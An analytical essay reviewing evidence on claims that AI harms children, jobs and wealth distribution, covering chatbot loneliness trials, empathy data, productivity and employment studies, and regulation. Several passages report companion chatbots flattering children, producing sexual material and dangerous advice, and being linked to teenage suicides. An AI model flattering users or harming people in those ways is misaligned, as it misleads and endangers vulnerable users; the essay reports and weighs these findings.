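In a hypothetical group of 100 children, 40 are lonely for reasons unrelated to AI. The lonely children have more empty evenings, so 18 of them use AI every day, compared with only 15 of the other 60. Of the 33 daily users, 18 (55%) are therefore lonely, compared with 22 (33%) of the remaining 67 children. These invented numbers almost exactly match the survey result, even though AI made none of the children lonelier.

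A third factor could also cause both. A child who has just moved to a new town may have no friends yet and a lot of time for ChatGPT. Common Sense Media says its survey cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers can find out by choosing at random who uses a chatbot, which spreads lonely people evenly between the groups.

### What the trials found

The largest trial, from MIT and OpenAI, is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

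By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Those who spent the most time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start.

This last finding doesn't prove that chatbots isolate people, though news reports often treat it as proof. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, but people decided for themselves how long to talk, so the finding has the same weakness as the survey. Someone going through a divorce in the second week, for example, might talk to ChatGPT more and end the month lonelier. The average changes are no more conclusive, since every group used a chatbot and, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, holidays or the season could explain them.

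The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and they showed only small differences. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot. The lower dependence counts against the view that intimate conversations make people dependent.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or play word games without AI for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika made no significant difference to people's loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the study, the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. The trial had fewer than 100 people in each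 group, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Its results also may not apply to teenagers who talk to a chatbot character late into the night, because the participants were adults who had agreed to a minimum of ten minutes a day.

Other experiments found that companions help. In a week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session, and on four of the seven days they were clearly less lonely than a control group. This supports Jenny Kim's account of how she uses companions, but it doesn't address Haidt's worry that relief now removes the reason to do the hard work of making a friend. Loneliness may drive people to find company as hunger drives them to find food, so a chatbot that makes someone less lonely for an evening could leave them lonelier over a year.

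### Following people for a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later. In the second survey, those who used them most spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

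The link was weak. In a group of 100 users, someone who moved from the middle to about 16th place for intensity of chatbot use would typically drop only about seven places for time spent with people. The researchers also measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being together in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced human contact or made up for an existing lack of it. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. Almost two thirds of the original participants never answered the second survey, which could have distorted the results in either direction.

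Companions may well both ease loneliness and add to it. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by a chatbot at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Students with good support from real people got more of the benefit and less of the harm. If that holds for children, chatbots would be safest for those who already have good support from people and so need a chatbot least.

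Teenagers' reports don't suggest that AI companions have displaced their friends on a large scale. Among those who had used companions in Robb and Mann's survey, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent more time with companions. Two thirds of all the teenagers surveyed found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with friends. Among users, 39% said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion, most often how to start a conversation. However, a third of users had at least once discussed something important with a companion instead of a person.

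There appears to be no randomised trial of companion chatbots with children. The third link may be true for the small group who spend more time with chatbots than with friends, but nobody has shown that the chatbots caused this.

### Deaths and other severe harm

Averages can hide severe harm to individual children. In 2024 a 14-year-old American, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after becoming emotionally attached to a companion on Character.AI. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, which they blamed partly on his conversations with ChatGPT. Robb and Mann also mention a 17-year-old who became isolated and violent after using companions. In their organisation's tests, companions readily produced sexual material and dangerous advice. Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and some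 governments have since passed laws on companion chatbots.

Such cases can't show how common severe harm is, and it is rarely possible to know what would have happened without the chatbot. But the reassuring trials can't rule out rare severe harm. If a chatbot contributed to a death in one user out of 100,000, a trial with 981 people would have about a 1% chance of including such a person. With tens of millions of young users, the same rate would mean hundreds of deaths. Children may also keep quiet about bad experiences. In the 2026 survey, 17% of those who had used chatbots had seen something they thought was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of these had told a trusted adult.

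These deaths are a stronger reason for concern than anything Wierzycka says about empathy, but she doesn't mention them in any of her published remarks.

### Is empathy falling?

The best-known long-run measurements of empathy come from the psychologist Sara Konrath and colleagues, who study American college students. Since 1979, many researchers have given students the same questionnaire, which measures, among other things, empathic concern (how much they feel for people less fortunate than themselves) and perspective taking (how often they try to see things from another person's side). In 2011, Konrath's team combined data from 72 groups totaling nearly 14,000 students and found that both had fallen by 2009, with the steepest drop after 2000. This finding is probably the source of much of the talk about an empathy crisis.

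The team later extended the record to 2018 and found that empathic concern and perspective taking had both been rising since about 2008, reversing the earlier decline. Smartphones and social media spread through American colleges in those same years, so the record gives little support to the idea that more screen time must mean less empathy.

Neither study provides evidence about chatbots, because the data end four years before ChatGPT's release. The data also cover only American students, who rated their own empathy. Empathy may have fallen since, but data from one country that end with a rise don't support the worldwide collapse described in Moneyweb's summary.

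To test her claim, researchers would have to measure children's empathy before they started using a companion chatbot and again months or years later, and compare them with similar children who did not use one. Ideally they would also ask classmates and teachers, since a child who has become less empathetic may not notice the change. No published study of this kind has turned up. Fang and colleagues studied adults, and empathy was not among their four main outcomes.

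The experiments on quarrels offer the closest evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider how they saw things, which suggests how a chatbot might weaken empathy. A child who hurts a friend usually sees the friend's face and has to put up with an angry reply or a silent lunch break. A chatbot given only the child's version leaves this out. The philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly called other people's impatience painful but "valuable feedback" in Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026).

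Children who get thousands of flattering answers from chatbots and little feedback from friends would quite plausibly become worse at considering other people. But most children still get plenty of feedback from friends, and a chatbot could also ask a child after a quarrel how the other child felt. Chatbots can also be designed not to flatter. Cheng and colleagues modified one so that it did not endorse people's behaviour in their quarrels, and the people who talked to it were more willing to make amends than those who talked to the flattering version.

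## Has AI made economies and workers better off?

By June, Wierzycka was listing lost jobs and concentrated wealth ahead of the harm to children. The economic evidence is mixed. AI has made many individual tasks faster, and American users value it at well over $100 billion a year. But most executives have seen little effect on their firms, and economists disagree about whether AI has measurably raised national output. Employment has fallen among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, though nobody has proved that AI is the cause. The mass loss of white-collar jobs that she described had not happened by mid-2026.

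### One brochure, four measures

A designer at a small agency takes ten hours to make a brochure, and the client pays R10,000 for it. With AI she needs six hours, or 40% less time.

Whether the agency earns more depends on what she does with the other four hours. Its profit stays the same if she spends them waiting for the next client, but rises if the agency finds more clients, because it then sells more brochures for the same wages. This also raises the country's output per hour worked, which economists call labour productivity. But rival agencies can buy the same software. Once competition has pushed the price down to R6,000, the agency earns no more per hour than before, and each client saves R4,000.

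National statistics can miss a gain completely. If a baker makes her own brochure with a free chatbot instead of paying an agency R10,000, she has both the brochure and the money, but measured output may fall. National output doesn't include consumer surplus, which is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

### Single tasks

The evidence is best for single tasks, because researchers can compare similar workers with and without AI. The economist Alex Imas (2026) keeps a running review of such studies, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, which includes these five:

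| Workers | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support agents at an American software company | 14% to 15% more problems solved per hour, and 30% to 35% more among the less experienced |
| Nearly 5,000 programmers in three trials | 26% more completed code changes |
| 758 management consultants | 25% faster and 40% better work on tasks that suited AI, but 19 percentage points worse on tasks that didn't |
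| 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well | 19% slower |
| 640 small business owners in Kenya | No clear average change in revenue or profit |

The programmers who became slower had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. There were only 16 of them and they used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI. Their mistaken belief matters more, because several large estimates of AI's benefits come from asking people how much time they saved.

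For five months, the Kenyan owners could ask a chatbot for business advice over WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while the weakest did 8% to 10% worse.

All these studies tested models that are now old. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives a better idea of what AI can do today. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. At first, the best agent achieved this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

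The index covers freelance projects that someone can finish at a computer and hand over. Most jobs involve more than that, so this doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs. A client would also have to spend time working out which results were good enough, since more than half are not. Even so, the share of projects AI could complete acceptably rose from one in forty to two in five within thirteen months, so evidence about its economic effects goes out of date unusually fast.

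### What executives report

Most firms had yet to gain financially from doing tasks faster when Wierzycka went to Davos. The consultancy PwC released its annual survey there on 19 January, having questioned 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries the previous autumn. According to PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026), 56% had seen no significant financial benefit from AI, 33% reported either higher revenue or lower costs, and only 12% reported both.

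PwC also found that companies with strong "foundations" for AI were three times more likely to report meaningful returns. This may be true, but consultancies sell help building such foundations, and well-run companies probably do better with any new technology.

A second survey asked about productivity and jobs rather than financial returns. Central banks and university researchers questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 69% of the firms used AI. Yet 89% of executives said it had not changed labour productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. The estimated average productivity gain was 0.29%.

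The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to reduce employment by 0.7%, mostly through less hiring. Such optimism is common when American companies discuss their results with investors. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used an AI model to search about 490,000 transcripts of these calls. About 95% of the sentences connecting AI with productivity described gains that executives expected rather than gains they had already made, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fed study*. That share had barely changed since 2023.

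Some research on firms is more favourable. Imas summarises a study of more than 12,000 European firms, in which Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% and didn't reduce employment in the short run. Successful firms are more likely to buy AI, so firms that use it could be more productive even if AI had no effect. The researchers tried to remove this problem by matching the European firms with similar American ones, but that only works if the matched firms are alike in the ways that matter.

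AI use is also common but limited in Wierzycka's own industry. In *82% of South African Investment Managers Use AI*, Whitehead (2026) reported on a survey by the investment company 27four in which only 12% of managers used AI extensively. Sygnia's admission in June that its productivity gains had "yet to emerge" was therefore not unusual.

The PwC and NBER surveys are good evidence about the first three years of ChatGPT, and about what Wierzycka could have known in March. Executives answered them within a few months of the Remote Labor Index's launch, when the best agent scored 2.5%. They may answer differently in the next round.

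### American productivity in 2026

Economists have looked first for a national effect in the United States because it has both heavy AI use and detailed statistics. Labour productivity outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate. Productivity rose by about 0.9% during the quarter, which would add up to 3.6% if it continued for a year. Quarterly growth varies a lot, so the yearly figure is more reliable.

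Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote in an August paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) that productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about 2.2% a year from mid-2022. If the faster pace lasted for ten years, output per person would end up about 7% higher than at the slower pace. That would be a large benefit, but productivity grew even faster during the boom of 1995 to 2004.

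This acceleration began before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't have started it on its own, though it may have contributed later. In early 2026, just after productivity had grown by 2.8% in a year, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and Jason Furman, a former White House economist who had been sceptical, both argued that AI was beginning to show up in the figures. The yearly rate has since slowed to 2.1%, even though AI has improved greatly in the meantime. Many other things affect productivity, so the slowdown doesn't prove them wrong, but the national figures don't yet show a takeoff.

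Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, explains the faster growth differently. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since been reducing that surplus, which raises output per hour without any new technology. He found that hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries would cut back on hours or where productivity would speed up. However, his detailed industry data on productivity stop in 2024, so they don't cover the better AI of the past two years.

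Two other comparisons of industries found slightly more evidence that AI raises productivity. The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but AI use explained only about 3% of the differences in how much each industry had added to the national acceleration. Syverson also found a positive link, but it was too weak to rule out chance. The link became much stronger when he left out retail, where productivity had sped up with little use of AI, but he admitted that this result was on "thin statistical ice" because he had dropped an industry that didn't fit the pattern.

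Forecasts vary just as widely. Researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI, think current AI could add 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, down from the company's earlier estimate of 1.8. Most private-sector economists expect 0.1 to 0.3, according to the Canadian bank BMO.

### Why large gains on tasks can disappear in a national figure

AI's effect on a national economy depends on how many people use it, how much they use it and how much it helps (*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly). In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but many used it only briefly.

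The NBER summary makes a rough calculation possible. American employees used AI for an average of about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If they got 25% more done in those hours, close to the gain in the programmers' trials, the increase in their total output would be:

4.5% × 25% = about 1.1%

This averages less than 0.4 percentage points a year over the three years after ChatGPT's release. A change in immigration or a few months of cautious hiring could easily hide it.

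Even this calculation assumes that saving time on one task speeds up the whole job. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it. If writing the code takes three days of a ten-day project, AI that halves the writing time shortens the project by only 15%. Workers may also spend some of the saved time on longer breaks, which they will enjoy but which don't raise output.

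Firms also have to train people and reorganise their work before they get much out of AI. National accounts treat most of this effort as a cost, although it is an investment. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and their colleague Daniel Rock call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity falls below actual productivity at first and rises above it later. By their estimates for earlier technologies, the first phase can last well over a decade.

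This is a reasonable account of what happened with electric motors and computers. It also makes the optimists' position hard to test, because disappointing figures fit the theory as well as good ones do.

### How much would you want for giving up AI?

Surveys can measure some of the benefits that national output leaves out. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. If 40% of people refuse $50, for example, then about 40% value a month of AI at more than $50. By fitting a curve to the answers at all seven amounts, the researchers estimated the average value at $124.50 a month. They then multiplied this by the number of adult users and by twelve:

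$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion a year

Subtracting subscription fees is unnecessary because someone who gives up a paid chatbot also saves the fee and will accept a smaller payment. The answer therefore already measures what people gain beyond what they pay.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value to users at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the most recent growth came from new users.

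Most of the surplus comes from a minority of enthusiastic users. Half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month. If everyone valued it at that amount, the surplus would total only about $16 billion. But 12% of people turned down even $500. The researchers didn't count any value above that, so the true average may be higher than $124.50.

People were also answering a survey question, and they might behave differently if they were really offered the cash. Even so, it is hard to believe that the right number is zero, so "zero value" fails here too as a statement about gross value.

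The method does not test her claim about net value, because it counts whatever people want to keep, whether or not it is good for them. A student who can no longer face an essay without ChatGPT might demand a very large payment to give it up, and so might a lonely man who talks to it every night. The method would count both as large benefits. It also leaves out harm to other people, the companies' profits and any effect on science. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say theirs is "not a full welfare analysis" and mention digital addiction and lost expertise among the things they did not count.

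### Are entry-level jobs disappearing?

Wierzycka told van Niekerk that AI was disrupting the job market in the "current tense, rather than future tense", with "mass dislodgement" of entry-level and white-collar jobs. She would have heard similar predictions at Davos, and opposing ones. Shontell (2026) reported in *CEOs at Davos were split* that Amodei thought software engineers were six to twelve months from being obsolete. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI, considered such worries overblown.

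The best evidence for her warning comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and sorted occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the less exposed ones.

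Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and the declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. One possible reason for the difference between age groups is that AI is good at textbook knowledge, while experienced workers also know things nobody has written down.

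*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) says that it hasn't shown AI to be the cause of the gap, but concludes that AI may well be playing a meaningful part. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education that each occupation requires. It is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. But the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms.

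Two other studies point the same way. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used the résumés of 62 million American workers and found that firms adopting generative AI then employed fewer juniors than other firms, while the number of senior staff hardly changed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. However, fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees overall as other firms.

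In the most careful study to find no effect, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out any average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut jobs either, even for people early in their careers. In the United States, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the think tank Brookings found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after the release.

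Morgan Frank and colleagues raise a different objection. They found that unemployment risk in American occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and that graduates were already finding it harder to get those jobs. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, which might explain part of the decline.

These results conflict less than they seem to. People aged 22 to 25 make up a small share of the workforce, so a severe fall in their hiring hardly changes an average over all workers. In the ADP records, total employment rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The Danish data also end in 2024, around when the American gap first became statistically clear in calculations that account for each firm's overall hiring.

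The evidence therefore partly supports Wierzycka's warning about entry-level jobs, but not her claim that white-collar jobs in general are already disappearing on a mass scale. She may still be right about the future, since even the ADP records stop before the models of late 2026 came out.

### Translators

Sidley's example of displacement was translation, where the evidence is older and more specific. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of Oxford University compared local job markets across the United States between 2010 and 2023. The number of translators grew more slowly where people adopted Google Translate faster. They estimate that there would otherwise have been about 28,000 more translation jobs.

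Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the main cause was simpler translation software. Newer chatbots translate better and can adjust the tone. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

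Translation is unusually easy to replace because the client sends a text and gets a text back, and an adequate version is often enough for a hotel website or a product manual. A nurse or an office manager does many different tasks in a day, most of which don't arrive as a document. What happens to translators may also happen to other people who sell finished texts, but it is a poor guide to white-collar work as a whole.

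AI translation has cut translators' income, but everybody else has gained a lot from it. A migrant can read a letter from the tax office for free, and a small exporter can write to customers in Portuguese. These gains may add up to more than the lost fees, but the translators are still worse off.

### Who gets the gains?

Most of the benefit from everyday use of AI has so far gone to consumers. In remarks published by Ivey Business School, Avinash Collis estimated that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024, while the companies providing it earned about $7 billion in the United States. On these figures, consumers received about 93% of the total. The economist William Nordhaus similarly found that innovators kept only about 3% of the social gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

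Wierzycka was talking about wealth, though, which these figures barely measure. Wealth includes the profits that investors expect in future years. By the valuations she gave van Niekerk, the value of Anthropic alone rose by $889 billion in about a year, or five times the yearly consumer surplus of all American users. The comparison is loose, because a valuation covers many years of expected profit and part of the increase was new money from investors. Still, shareholders can sell their shares or use them to control a company, while users can't save or invest the convenience of a chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI were private when she spoke, so ordinary savers had little chance to own shares in them directly.

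Wierzycka is right that a small group has become enormously richer, even though millions of users benefit as well. The gains are also uneven among users. By the surplus estimate, the average user gains about $1,500 a year, but the median user gains less than $140.

When researchers give everyone the same AI tool, weaker workers often catch up. Imas describes an Argentine experiment with 1,174 adults in which AI closed about three quarters of the gap between people with more and less education on a business task. But when workers choose for themselves whether to use AI, better-paid office workers use it the most, and managers use it nearly twice as much as front-line staff. Unless that changes, AI is likely to widen differences in pay.

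AI hasn't raised pay much yet. In Danish firms that provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no matching rise in wages. In the American payroll data, base pay in occupations exposed to AI barely changed either. The clearest harm is to young people who don't get hired, and average wages don't include them.

None of these studies covers South Africa, where well over half of the people under 25 who want a job can't find one. A free AI tutor or translator could be worth more there than in Denmark, but AI could also do more harm there if it replaced the call-centre jobs that give people their first work.

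## Could AI be deleted, or regulated as she asks?

Nobody can delete AI any more, because people all over the world have their own copies of capable models. Governments could still stop companies from selling AI and make new models much harder to train, but they would lose better breast screening as well as chatbots. Regulation is more practical, and by December 2026 a few governments had rules for chatbots that act as children's friends. But hardly any law in force dealt with the loss of entry-level jobs or the concentration of power, the harms Wierzycka put first in June.

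### What a company can switch off

ChatGPT and Claude run on computers that their developers own or rent. Users send questions and receive answers over the internet but never have a copy of the model, so its developer can withdraw it from everyone at once.

On 12 June, three days after Wierzycka told van Niekerk about her delete button, the US Commerce Department informed Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

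So one government directive to one company was enough to take an AI product away from people worldwide. But the models still existed, and in November Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public.

### What nobody can recall

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a question into an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file for anyone to download. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, is a 500-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model that large takes several expensive chips, but smaller models run on a good laptop with no internet connection.

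The Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight model in January 2025, and other Chinese developers, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, compete with OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way. Anyone with enough computing power can use these models however they like, including for cyberattacks, as Graham Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, a firm in Cape Town that had downloaded its model could keep using it and pass copies to others. A court could order people to destroy their copies, but no authority could search every drive. The copies would fall behind newer models but would still work. Engineers could also build new models, because the basic design of large language models has been public since 2017, in a paper that Wierzycka mentioned to van Niekerk.

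### What a ban could still stop

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The data centres that house them are hard to hide because they can use as much electricity as a city. Governments acting together could cut off the supply of chips, close the largest data centres and forbid big training runs. They could also ban the sale of AI and punish app stores and payment companies that helped sell it. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

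A ban like this would work best against ordinary consumer products. A 13-year-old who talks to a chatbot character at night is probably using an app or a website, and few children would set up an open-weight model instead. Banning sales could therefore end much of the harm to children that Wierzycka describes. It would do far less to stop a criminal who already has a copy of such a model.

An American ban on publishing weights might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026).

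The larger problem is that if governments banned "the whole lot", they would also ban useful AI. Swedish radiologists would lose the reading time that AI saves them, and biologists could keep AlphaFold's existing predictions but couldn't use it to make new ones. Depending on how the law defined AI, banks might lose the software that detects stolen cards. A sensible legislator would exempt such uses, which would amount to regulating AI rather than deleting it.

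### Which of her harms do rules already cover?

Wierzycka has not said in any published remark what "regulate against it" should mean in practice. The table matches the harms she names with some of the closest existing rules.

| Harm | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots as children's best friends | California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions | In force |
| Chatbots that manipulate children into staying | Washington State's law on companion chatbots | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
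| Homework done by ChatGPT | Ohio's requirement that school districts have an AI policy | In force, but each district decides what its policy says |
| Lost entry-level jobs | South Africa's duty to consult workers before retrenchment | In force, but doesn't help people whom nobody hires |
| Concentrated wealth and power | Competition law | In force, but not written for AI |
| AI agents that no human controls | European Union (EU) rules on human oversight of high-risk AI | Mostly postponed to December 2027 |

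SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, less than three weeks before the Davos meeting. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs. Their operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and must make clear that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human. It must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue.

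These protections are useful, especially after the deaths described earlier, but they do little about Wierzycka's complaint that a chatbot tells children what they want to hear. The girl whose friend forgot her birthday could get a reminder every three hours, and between reminders the chatbot could still tell her she was right to stop speaking to her friend. The reminder may not help much, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked just as well on adults when they knew it came from a machine.

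A stricter California bill, AB 1064, came much closer to what she wants. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put agreeing with the child ahead of the facts or the child's safety. Wierzycka would presumably have welcomed a complete ban on minors using such tools, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought it might lead to one.

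At the Davos town hall, Tegmark proposed going further by requiring safety trials before sale. He said that a company must first test a pill that might make teenagers suicidal, but can sell an "AI girlfriend" to 12-year-olds without any such trial. Even a sandwich shop, he said, must pass an inspection before it opens. According to Digital Watch, he also said that biotechnology "didn't collapse" when the United States began to regulate drugs. Requiring trials before sale is the best available model for what Wierzycka says about children, because it puts the burden of proof on the seller.

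School rules can't do much about homework, because a school can ban chatbots in class and set supervised exams but can't see what pupils do at home. China's education ministry has told primary schools that pupils should not use open-ended generative AI on their own, but that guidance also depends on parents to enforce it at home.

South African employers must consult workers before dismissing them for technological reasons. But AI seems to hurt young people mostly because firms don't advertise jobs they otherwise would, and a law about dismissals doesn't cover that. A bill introduced in the US Senate in November 2025 would make large companies report the jobs they cut because of AI and the vacancies they leave unfilled. This would provide better evidence but wouldn't save any jobs.

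Competition authorities can block mergers and punish companies that abuse a dominant position, but they can't stop investors from valuing AI companies so highly. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told the same town hall that a handful of companies dominate AI because they built up huge stores of data and computing power in earlier decades. She dismissed much talk of AI ethics as painting "smiley faces on the side of the bomber" and doubted that ordinary regulation could fix the problem.

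Strict rules may even concentrate power further. The economic historian Johan Fourie (2026), in *What SA's next AI policy should say*, warns that large AI companies can shape complicated safety rules to suit themselves. They can also afford the lawyers, while a start-up often can't. Wierzycka wants less AI and less concentrated power, but a licensing system could give her somewhat less AI while making power more concentrated.

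### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a short list of practices and permits everything else, with conditions that depend on the risk. Since February 2025 it has prohibited using AI to exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, to score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or, with narrow exceptions, to read emotions at work or school. The first of these bans could apply to an AI companion that harms children. Companies may sell high-risk systems, which include those that mark exams or choose job applicants, if they manage the risks, keep records and let a human step in, though the EU has postponed most of these duties to December 2027. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, and developers of general-purpose models have to document them and, for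 the most powerful ones, assess and reduce serious risks. Most other software, such as a spam filter, faces few or no new duties.

### The nearest organised proposals

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. It demands a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that such AI can be built safely. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

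The signatories want to stop a future system, superintelligence, rather than remove the present ones, as Wierzycka wants. They accept in their statement that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, and someone could sign it and still use ChatGPT every day. If governments adopted the statement, children could still have chatbot friends, because those chatbots are nowhere near superintelligence.

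Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, have drafted a more detailed international agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit well below what the largest models already use, and move large groups of chips into monitored buildings. People could still use existing models. Inspectors would watch the chips because a building full of them is easy to find, unlike a copied file.

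In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes protections for workers and the public. Their worries about jobs and billionaires closely resemble those Wierzycka listed in June, but their proposal would also leave today's AI running. None of these proposals is law, and all are milder than hers.

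### The case against broad restriction

A general ban would sacrifice benefits that the evidence supports fairly well to prevent harms that are partly unproven. This is a strong objection to deleting AI but a weaker one to pausing new training, which would leave today's screening software and AI tutors in place and only delay future benefits. The delay would do real harm if AI is about to speed up medicine, as Amodei expects.

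Rival countries are another obstacle. If only the United States stopped, its companies' customers could switch to Chinese models. Researchers already think open weights are helping China catch up, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Each government might prefer that nobody race but still refuse to stop first. China has shown some concern about the risks, however. Graham Webster notes that President Xi Jinping called for openness in one of the four points of a July speech and for "security and controllability" in the next. Since both governments want control over AI, they have something to negotiate about, though that is far short of an agreement to stop.

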